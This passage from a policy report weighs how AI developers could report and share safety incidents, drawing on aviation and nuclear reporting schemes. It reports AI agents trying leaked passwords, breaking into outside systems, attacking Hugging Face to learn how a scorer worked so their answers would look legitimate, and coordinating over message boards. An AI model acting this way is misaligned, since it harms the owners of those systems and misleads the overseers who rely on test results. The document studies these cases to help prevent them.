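They seldom named fear of prosecution as their first reason for not reporting, though. Shame and the effort of filling in a report also discouraged them. *Drawing the Line*, Hudson's paper on Dutch reporting rules, adds that people may not bother to report when they expect nothing to change. A promise of immunity would do little to change that expectation.

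### Denmark offers protection

Denmark changed its law before it had a scandal on the scale of the Dutch one. In 2000, the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why its members were afraid to report, and parliament passed a new law the following year. Controllers, pilots and others must now report safety problems and can be fined if they don't. The law protects anyone who reports within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

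Danish air traffic controllers' reports of separation losses, in which aircraft come too close together, roughly tripled under a new reporting system, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety, gives a much larger increase in total reports, from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year. Comparing those totals is misleading because, as Hudson explains, controllers had previously reported only separation losses, and the new law covered many other events.

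Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's 2003 paper for an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*. The authorities received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24 percent of them on air traffic control.

Controllers filed 20 reports in the first 24 hours, which suggests that many had been waiting for protection or that managers had advertised the system well. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, had written to every controller and held briefings to address their concerns. It also set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists who told controllers what had come of their reports.

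It's impossible to say how much of the increase was due to legal protection, because Denmark simultaneously made reporting compulsory, which for pilots had been voluntary. A duty to report without protection might have produced many reports, but only of incidents people were comfortable disclosing. Protection without a duty would have left busy people free not to report. The Danish case is therefore good evidence that the two measures together increase reporting, but weak evidence that immunity alone does.

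### Fewer reports or fewer failures?

A fall in the number of reports can mean that safety improved and fewer events occurred, or that people became less open and reported a smaller share of them.

A change in reporting is a much more plausible explanation for the Dutch figures than a change in safety. For safety alone to account for them, controllers would have had to cut their incidents by 42 percent in two years and then let them rise by two thirds between 2003 and 2004. If there were instead 60 incidents every year, the share reported would have dropped from 75 percent to 43 percent and then recovered, which fits much better with what the controllers were saying at the time.

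Some rises in reporting are harder to interpret. Reported errors by American air traffic controllers rose by more than 50 percent between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. The FAA attributed most of this to new voluntary and automated reporting programmes, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) found that part of the increase was real. An agency that treats every rise in reports as a sign of openness could miss a growing safety problem.

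Investigators can separate the two by comparing reports with a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as radar recordings or flight data. They can also combine several reporting systems. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, which included at least ten that supplemented the main one. That rate is probably unusually high, since few people would blame a pilot for a wildlife collision.

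### Companies and their employees

Most people who report to aviation schemes do so as individuals, and many need a licence to work. An exchange between AI developers has a few rival firms as its members, though the engineers and researchers inside those firms have more in common with pilots than the firms do.

| | Pilots and controllers | AI developers | Developers' employees |
|---|---|---|---|
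| Number of reporters | Many | A few | Many |
| What they risk by reporting | Licence, job or prosecution | Customers, lawsuits or secrets | Job or reputation |
| Information lost if one stops | Usually little | Often a lot | Usually little |
| Chance that others notice | Low | Higher | Low |
| Who can negotiate for them | Often a union | Executives and lawyers | Often nobody |

One controller who stops reporting barely affects a national system, but one developer leaving a group of six could take away a sixth of the reports or much more. The US government's exchange of cyberattack indicators lost a large share of its contributions when one agency stopped sharing. The remaining developers would at least know which firm had left and could ask what would bring it back, as the FAA knew which airlines and unions had to agree in the American programmes. But Delta took more than two years to return,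 and a developer that stayed away that long could miss several generations of models.

A developer that reported only what it was comfortable sharing, as the Dutch controllers did, would still count as a member, so its partners would have no obvious time to start negotiating. A renewal date could help by making all six firms discuss what they had received from one another, but it would also give each firm a regular chance to leave.

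For employees, the American dispute is more relevant than the Dutch prosecution, because an AI engineer who makes a mistake is more likely to be fired than prosecuted. Some of the model misbehaviour that OpenAI's employees can flag will also involve human error, such as the on-call staff's advice in June 2026 to continue a test despite an alarm. If a developer dismissed people for a decision like that, their colleagues would have good reason to keep quiet about similar mistakes. They might still flag what a model had done, since the transcript would show it anyway, but leave out that they had skipped a check to meet a deadline.

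AI developers have an advantage over a control tower because they can search their records for failures nobody reported, as Anthropic did. But transcripts are much better evidence of what a model did than of why people let it happen. At Schiphol, somebody had to explain that the buttons were confusing before anyone could fix them.

Employees of AI developers also have weaker protection than American pilots had. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, the union and the regulator both sat on the committee that reviewed reports. At a developer, the managers who receive a report may also decide whether its author gets promoted. Developers could invite an outsider to review these reports, or run separate channels for different kinds of staff. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for groups such as dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians, and suggest that AI reporting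 could take a similar approach. A channel for contractors could be useful because someone who builds test environments might see a fault that the developer's own researchers would never notice.

No scheme can protect everything, so employees need to know in advance what isn't protected. Hudson recommends that prosecutors and people in the industry draw up a public list of unacceptable behaviour together, because people find a limit fairer when they have helped to set it. A developer's list might include deliberately switching off a monitor or falsifying a test result, but not accidentally leaving a connection open. The harder cases would be in between, such as ignoring an alarm after a hundred false ones. Regular discussions of real examples, like those in the Netherlands, could help staff predict how managers would treat such cases.

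If employees at one firm stop reporting failures internally, other firms could stop sharing too. The developer would have fewer failures to share, and its partners may suspect that it is holding back. It could check whether employees are reporting less by comparing what they flag with what automatic monitoring finds. Suppose monitoring catches 100 failures in each of two quarters, and employees independently flagged 60 of them in the first quarter but only 30 in the second. Since monitoring caught as many failures as before, the models have probably not become safer. The developer would have reason to find out what had frightened its staff, and could show its partners that the missing reports had never reached the people who decide what to share.

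## Shared bodies and reporting standards

A developer whose staff report failures freely still has to get the lessons to other companies that need them. It can contact those companies one at a time or send a report to a shared body. The report then has to pass through several steps before it can prevent another failure, and the process can fail at any of them.

### The path of a report

In the invented example from earlier, an agent found an old password in a log file and tried it on a supplier's server. Its developer has to write up the event and send it to the right place, which outsiders find hard to locate. Zhu and colleagues found that experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. A member of an exchange would know where to send the report, but its lawyers might cut it down to "an agent attempted unauthorised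 access", which is too little detail for anyone to reproduce the event.

The body's staff then hide who sent the report. Besides the company's name, the model, the contractor or the date can identify the sender, especially in a small group. If the staff also delete where the password was and how the agent reasoned, the report protects the sender but is useless to everyone else. The staff could instead wait until three members have reported the same fault and describe the cases together. But if such reports arrive once a month, the warning goes out two months after the first report.

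Someone also has to decide how urgent the report is. Staff who rank reports by damage would put the login attempt near the bottom because it failed. They would do better to ask what would have happened if the password had still worked. They also shouldn't pass everything on, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that members can receive low-value noise without context or priority.

The supplier needs a warning about the password, and other developers need one about the unintended connection. Warnings can come late or reach the wrong person. OpenAI discovered in August that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal in June, but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A shared body with a good contact list could have sent the warning to the right person,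 but it could not have prevented the delay before OpenAI reported the break-in. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some recipients want a deep analysis and others want to know immediately. A short warning followed by a fuller report would suit both.

Finding the cause takes longer. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. In the invented case, the agent tried the password in 14 of 200 runs, so an analyst who repeated the task ten times would have a nearly even chance of never seeing it. The agent's own account may also be wrong. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends treating it as a claim and relying on logs kept by the system the agent acted on. A shared body that heard from both the developer and the supplier could compare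 their evidence.

The published lesson might be to keep passwords out of any file an agent can read and to block unapproved network connections. Anything vaguer wouldn't help other developers much, and more detail might help an attacker.

Finally, someone has to find out whether other developers followed the advice. Shared bodies can easily skip this step because they already have a publication to show for their work. For AI, the check could be fairly easy. The body could give its members a test environment containing a planted password and ask how often their agents try to use it.

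### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had an internal reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

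The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a national reporting programme in 1975 so that such warnings would reach other airlines. It offered people who reported some protection from discipline, but pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that licensed them and punished them for breaking its rules. Within months the FAA agreed to hand the reports to NASA, which knew a lot about aviation and had no power over anyone's licence. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

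Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter without keeping a copy, and removes or generalises other details that could identify someone, such as the airline and the exact date. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA instead passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

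The strip is valuable to a pilot because it proves that they filed a report. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The mistake must have been inadvertent and not involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

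NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the early years and now receives roughly 8,300 a month. It has received more than two million in total and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Its staff alert the FAA, airports or manufacturers to urgent hazards, publish a monthly newsletter, and maintain a public, searchable database of de-identified reports.

NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. It also can't tell from the reports how common a hazard is, since people choose what to report and NASA doesn't verify most of it. Some pilots presumably report mainly to get the immunity, but that does little harm if their accounts are honest.

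For AI, this model would suit employees better than companies. One pilot's report is hard to single out among 100,000 others, while a report from OpenAI would be one of a handful. But an engineer at OpenAI could tell an outside body about a skipped safety check, much as pilots do, and the body could combine it with accounts from engineers elsewhere. The developers would have to agree not to punish engineers who report, as the FAA did with pilots.

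### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies were more like the AI developers, because there were only a few dozen of them and everyone knew which plants they ran. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators wrongly believed the reactor had too much cooling water and cut the supply, and part of the core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, had made much the same mistake in September 1977. Their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time, but nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

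The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the companies' belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin all of them. INPO collects accounts of events at the plants, works out which events matter to other plants and sends its members recommendations.

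About every two years, INPO also sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends a week or two watching people work, interviewing them and inspecting equipment. It also checks whether the plant has carried out INPO's earlier recommendations, whereas NASA has no power to check whether anyone has acted on its alerts. The team then presents its findings to the company's chief executive.

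INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which the chief executives see how every company has done. An executive whose plant has a poor rating has to face colleagues who think it endangers their own plants. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting them. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO.

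These pressures did not work quickly at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, which INPO criticised for years without getting lasting improvements. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO's president sent a scathing assessment to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and its two top executives soon left.

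INPO wasn't the only reason they left, since the regulator had already closed the plant and the closure was costing the owner a great deal of money. A confidential review can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, and neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed it.

AI developers would find it harder than utilities did to review one another. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. If Google's engineers spent two weeks watching Anthropic test an unreleased model, they would learn a lot that has nothing to do with safety. Reviewers could come from METR or a university instead, though they might know less about running tests on that scale. The power that the commission used at Peach Bottom also probably made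 INPO's advice more persuasive, and no regulator has that power over American AI developers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Forum's exchange is much narrower than INPO's. Its six members agreed to share only vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to act autonomously.

An agent's break-in might count as evidence of a capability of concern, and a gap in its test environment might count as a weakness. A decision by on-call staff to ignore an alarm is harder to classify, although other developers could learn from it. A company could probably share all three under the agreement if it wanted to, but it could also cite the lack of a separate category for incidents as a reason not to.

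Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving safeguards, monitoring and evaluations, and generating training data that corrects a known safety gap. If OpenAI shared a jailbreak, Google could use it to protect Gemini, but presumably not to win OpenAI's customers. The rule makes sharing less risky, but it would be hard to enforce because engineers who learn how a competitor's model fails will still know it when they return to their other work.

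The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared information from all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, requests about subjects such as biology or hacking that could have harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

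This is more than a statement of good intentions, but outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works because the Forum has not published how many reports members sent, how quickly warnings went out, or which repairs followed. One company could have supplied nearly all the reports. Both the February update and the May brief predate the Hugging Face breach, so they can't show how members behaved after it. The best-known private warning of that summer, about the open connections in Irregular's tests, seems to have passed through the contractor.

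The Forum defends the narrow scope as a way to give the teams that build solutions the information they need. It also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers a legal duty to report. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither requires the Forum to keep the number of reports secret.

### SAFE, a proposal without the main developers

The alliance around Nvidia proposed a broader exchange, called SAFE. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft for comment on 4 August. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, helped to write it, according to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

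Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report one that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). This second rule would also cover human errors, such as letting an agent continue despite an alarm. Some near misses would count too. Companies would have to report a case even if the model believed its target was simulated, so Anthropic would have had to report its July cases.

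| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish preliminary facts | 30 days, where appropriate |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

The schedule sensibly has companies report facts before explanations. Cybersecurity Dive notes that publication would be subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a company could easily delay it.

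Anthropic would have met the deadlines for reporting and publishing its July cases if they run from when a developer identifies an incident, because it published four business days after finding the three break-ins. Google took about seven weeks to confirm Gemini's, so it would have needed one of the exceptions. Like OpenAI's own targets, these deadlines would not address failures that go undetected, such as Anthropic's January break-in.

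SAFE's reviews would cover models, safeguards, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. The exchange could turn the results into tests and detection rules for other companies. No single company or part of the industry would control the findings, and governments could take part as "non-controlling observers".

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's system and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. The comparison mixes up two parts of aviation safety. NASA relies on voluntary reports, while accident investigators use flight recorders. SAFE would try to combine the two by having companies report their own failures and preserve the prompts, the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. These records could allow much better analysis than NASA can do from a pilot's recollection. But companies would be expected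 to provide more than NASA's reporters do and would get less in return, because the draft includes no formal legal protection.

Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", which may be because the companies with the most to lose hadn't joined. The alliance includes Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the Forum, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that in October the alliance's website still did not list Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Those four had disclosed nearly all the known break-ins by AI agents that year, so SAFE would start without the companies whose records would be most useful to it.

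When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was absent, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the Linux Foundation was still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of companies. He did not say whether OpenAI was one of them. He acknowledged that some companies would ask whether sharing was good for their business.

Developers of closed models may also be uneasy about the alliance's broader purpose. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes open models as "foundational to secure AI". Anthropic would be sending reports of its most embarrassing failures to an organisation that promotes a different way of releasing models. But SAFE promises to treat open and closed systems equally, and OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so this is at most part of the explanation.

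SAFE was still a proposal open for comment in early September, and the alliance does not appear to have since announced that it is accepting reports.

### Reporting to the American government

Developers can already report to the government under guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term. The guidance mostly covers practical matters, such as what to save after an agent misbehaves.

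The agencies want developers to keep whatever investigators need to reconstruct the event. That can include the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and versions saved during training. It can also include the test environment, network logs and any actions that the controls blocked, according to National Law Review. The logs should be time-stamped and tamper-resistant. People should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a closely related model might make the same mistake.

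To find the cause, investigators would trace what the agent did and check whether similar agents had done the same. The developer would then repair the controls and replay the agent's original actions to see whether the repaired controls would have caught them. This is a better test than asking engineers whether they have fixed the problem, but it can't prove that the environment is secure, because an agent that meets a new barrier may try another route.

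The guidance also covers how to respond to incidents during training. A developer should avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect later. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever it writes about breaking out of a test, the model may learn to break out without writing about it, which would make the logs look better without making the model any less dangerous.

Once a developer has met its legal duties, it can voluntarily report an incident or near miss to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want to know what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. They also ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with incident responders at affected organisations, and to share lessons with companies that provide models, tests or infrastructure.

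NIST resembles NASA in that it has technical expertise and doesn't punish the companies that report to it. But voluntary guidance can't give those companies immunity, and the NSA is an intelligence agency, which may put off foreign developers. It is also unclear what developers would get in return for reporting. NIST plans a community where organisations can exchange lessons about incidents, according to MeriTalk. That could give developers some feedback, if the agencies pass on what they learn from the reports.

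A break-in by an agent may also reveal an ordinary software flaw, which a developer can report through Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for such flaws. Repairing that flaw may not stop the next agent from behaving the same way when it finds a different one. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it should never have reached, there may be "no patch to issue".

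### How the bodies compare

| | Recipient | Confidentiality | Feedback | Power to exclude | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | A government agency that doesn't regulate aviation | Staff remove identities | Alerts, newsletter and searchable reports | None | De-identified reports |
| INPO | An institute the operators founded | Reviews and ratings stay private | Plant reviews and recommendations | Can suspend a member, which would threaten its insurance | Very little |
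| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Private, with limits on use | Information from other members | Not public | General summaries |
| SAFE (draft) | A proposed neutral exchange | First report is confidential | Analysis, tests and recommended controls | Not settled | Preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate |
| NIST and NSA | Two government AI centres | No specific promise known | Not settled | None | Left mainly to the developer |

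NASA does not need to exclude anyone because a pilot who never reports does little harm to the others. In a small exchange, a company that only listens gains an advantage over its partners, so the power to exclude matters more. INPO can also discover whether a quiet member is hiding something, because its teams visit the plants. Neither the Forum nor SAFE has announced anything similar.

### What a common format adds

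A developer that wanted to use several of these channels might have to describe the same event several times. Zhu and colleagues found that organisations collect different information and use incompatible categories of harm. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) sets out a common format with 29 items, including what happened, how severe the harm was, who was affected and what the system was meant to do. Only a few are compulsory, so someone who knows little about the system can still file a report.

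If Anthropic filed an agent's failed login under "credential misuse" and Google filed a similar event under "sandbox escape", an analyst searching for either phrase would find only one of them. If both reporting forms included questions about what the agent could reach, what it tried and what stopped it, the analyst could see that the companies had the same problem. The OECD designed its format for every kind of AI incident, including discrimination and physical injuries, so an exchange about agents would need to add questions like these.

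Each additional answer on an incident reporting form makes the reporter easier to identify. For example, half the developers might use a certain contractor, but perhaps only one used it in May to test an unreleased model on a particular task. A shared body could collect the full form and pass on only some of the answers. A company could still answer dishonestly, however well the form is designed.

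Governments are considering something similar. According to The Straits Times, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested on 28 October that interested countries start a small pilot. They would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Starting small is sensible, but a company may want to know which governments will read its report before it considers the categories.

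### Whether closed clubs serve the public

A body run by the companies it is supposed to improve may protect them instead. It can reassure legislators without changing much, or write standards that suit its members and burden their competitors. Critics have a new reason to worry because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

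The authority would set norms for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 2026). Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would shut competitors out of setting the standards. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern.

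Nvidia's alliance is open to far more companies, but Nvidia has interests too. Weatherford told Tech.eu that the company was trying to "get in front of" the debate in Washington about regulating AI. A company that wants to avoid regulation can still build a useful exchange, though it may be tempted to announce success early.

Defenders of closed bodies argue that people are more candid when outsiders can't read what they say. The nuclear industry made this argument in court after the Critical Mass Energy Project, a watchdog group, tried to obtain INPO reports held by the regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop providing such information voluntarily. The group had a legitimate interest in the safety of nuclear plants, but plant managers would probably have admitted less if they had expected their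 reports to become public.

The experience of pilots and nuclear operators strongly supports this defence, but it justifies less secrecy than the Forum practises. NASA publishes the reports it receives without identifying who made them. INPO tells the public very little, but the regulator can read INPO's reports and sends its own inspectors to the plants, so the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the industry's word that its private system works. Nobody outside the Forum's membership is known to have comparable access to its exchange.

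The Forum could let an independent auditor read its files and publish the number of reports, the usual time between a report and a warning, and the share of warnings that led members to change something. It could also disclose how many of the six members had contributed, without naming them. Even these totals might identify a contributor in a month with few reports, especially just after a public failure, so publishing them once a year would be safer.

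## Sharing attack prompts, evaluation sets and transcripts

An incident report can describe what went wrong, but another developer often needs the prompts, test questions or transcripts themselves to find out whether its own models would do the same. These are riskier to share. The recipient can copy a dataset in seconds and use it for something the sender never agreed to. The data may no longer work as a test once a model has trained on it. The files can also contain stolen passwords or dangerous instructions, or reveal to a competitor how the sender trains and tests its models.

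A developer can publish a dataset in full, publish it with details removed, or let selected people read it under agreed conditions. It can also keep the dataset private and run other people's tests on it.

### Attack prompts

A collection of jailbreaks is most useful to developers whose models have the weaknesses it exploits. They can run the jailbreaks against their own models and block the ones that work. Small developers probably have the most to gain, because they can't pay many people to look for attacks.

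A leak would give attackers a list of prompts to try, though the damage depends on when it happens. A prompt is of little use to attackers once every affected developer has blocked it. Before then, the leak hurts whichever developer is slowest to respond. Some models stay exposed permanently, because a developer can't update downloaded copies of an open model.

Removing the part that makes an attack work would protect everyone, but the recipient could no longer use it for testing. Controlled access therefore suits new attacks, and the prompts can be published later if they have become harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum's members have shared "jailbreak repositories" in this way, under arrangements meant to keep the material confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

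Open release can work for milder material. In 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by hired testers to make its models say something harmful. Researchers could study them without asking permission, and most of the attempts would presumably have little effect on a model from 2026.

Developers can also share a defence instead of the attacks. ROOST, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox helped to launch in February 2025, provides free online safety tools. Later that year it worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that checks text against any written policy the user supplies. A small company can use it without seeing a jailbreak. But attackers can also download it and test prompts against it in private until one gets past.

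Experts seem to favor the open approach. Those surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a free hub of security tools, guidance and teaching materials first for cost-effectiveness, five places above better sharing of information and incidents.

### Evaluation sets

A developer that trains a model on attack prompts may make it safer, but can no longer use those prompts to measure how well it resists new attacks. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 attack prompts, and the developer trains it on a random half of them until it refuses all 500. It will then fail on about 50 of the 1,000 prompts instead of 100, even if it is no better at resisting attacks it hasn't seen.

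Contamination occurs when a model trains on the questions later used to test it. It often happens by accident, because models train on huge amounts of internet text that may include published tests. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to resemble those in a popular public test. Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both. A public test can therefore still be informative for some models, but it's hard to know which ones.

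Test writers often add a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find the files and remove them from their training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody has copied the questions without it.

Published information can also help a model during the test itself. ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July breach, had a public paper. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents had read it and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer. The agents went to great lengths to get around this check, which OpenAI apparently hadn't implemented. Anyone who wants to protect a test may need to keep its scoring method private as well as its answers.

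Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from correcting its faults. ExploitGym estimates that between 30 and 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and readers can take that into account when they see a low score. If a hidden test had the same fault, customers and regulators might compare models on questions that nobody could answer, without knowing it.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, shares only some of the prompts in AILuminate, the safety test it released in December 2024. The test has about 24,000 English prompts. Half are for practice, including a sample of 1,200 that anyone can download, and MLCommons keeps the other half for official tests. This lets developers see what kinds of prompts to expect without training on the official test prompts.

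The hidden half still isn't completely safe. A closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every question and could save it. MLCommons would need the developer to promise not to save the questions, or would have to run the model on someone else's machines. The developer might reasonably refuse the second option for fear of losing the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's evaluation sets for "dual-use" requests need more protection than most. These sets should mix harmful questions with harmless ones from biologists and security engineers, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless to these professionals. A leaked set could show attackers which requests developers allow and which they refuse, and any answers included with it might be dangerous. In February 2026 the Forum said it hoped to share more information about these resources later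 in the year. It also planned to give non-members some tools that were too sensitive to publish.

Controlled access seems right for this material, but it does not prevent contamination, since the Forum's members may train on what they receive to close a safety gap. If Google did this with a shared test, the other members would learn much less from Gemini's score on it. They could avoid this by setting aside some questions that nobody may train on.

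### Why people wanted the transcripts

Transcripts can show why an agent acted, which other records often can't. Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of the attackers' actions but still had to guess at the motive. It concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. A developer that hid the answers more carefully would therefore have left the main motive in place.

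John Schulman, one of the people asking for transcripts, wanted to know whether the top-level agent had been aware of the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour, according to Forlini. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Clem Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened", and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. He made both requests public on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

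Over the next seven weeks, the companies released records in several forms:

| Record | Date | Who could read it | What it contained | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's post-mortem | Late July | Anyone | Code and evidence from its systems | Had to infer the agents' motive |
| OpenAI's technical report | 26 August | Anyone | 37 pages, nearly all text | No prompt, code or real messages between agents |
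| OpenAI's transcripts | 29 July to 16 August | Three outside researchers | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning | Six days on site; 30 raw excerpts in the public report |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 transcript | 9 September | Anyone | One full incident | Promised in "lightly redacted" form |
| Anthropic's other incident transcripts | Agreed by 9 September | METR | Incident transcripts and others beyond them | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

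OpenAI's own report was the least useful of these reports for anyone trying to reproduce the failure. It omitted even the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Three researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research read transcripts at its offices. METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

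The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their published report. Their private report had more than 100 quotations of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. OpenAI didn't explain the limit further, but a competitor could use long samples of reasoning to learn how OpenAI trains its models or to train its own. The researchers said they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions.

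The researchers' first dataset had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. They substantially revised their report, so the first selection alone would have given them a poorer picture of the incident, even though OpenAI seems to have chosen it in good faith.

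To check for missing transcripts, they also took 100 random messages that agents had left for one another and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The check is clever because an agent whose transcript is missing can still leave a trace in another agent's record. It would not work for an agent that acted alone, and OpenAI also supplied the messages.

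In one case, the researchers checked data without receiving it. The agents' message board was part of a store of about 20 million entries, and the researchers worked directly with only the 1.2 million that looked like messages. They examined the rest with an OpenAI employee and confirmed that it did not look like deliberate communication. Developers could use this approach more widely by running an outsider's search on their own transcripts and returning only the results, but the outsider would have to trust them to search every transcript.

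Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had asked for the logs in August, objected in a letter of 2 September that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He also complained that the investigators couldn't examine the agents' message boards from May or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

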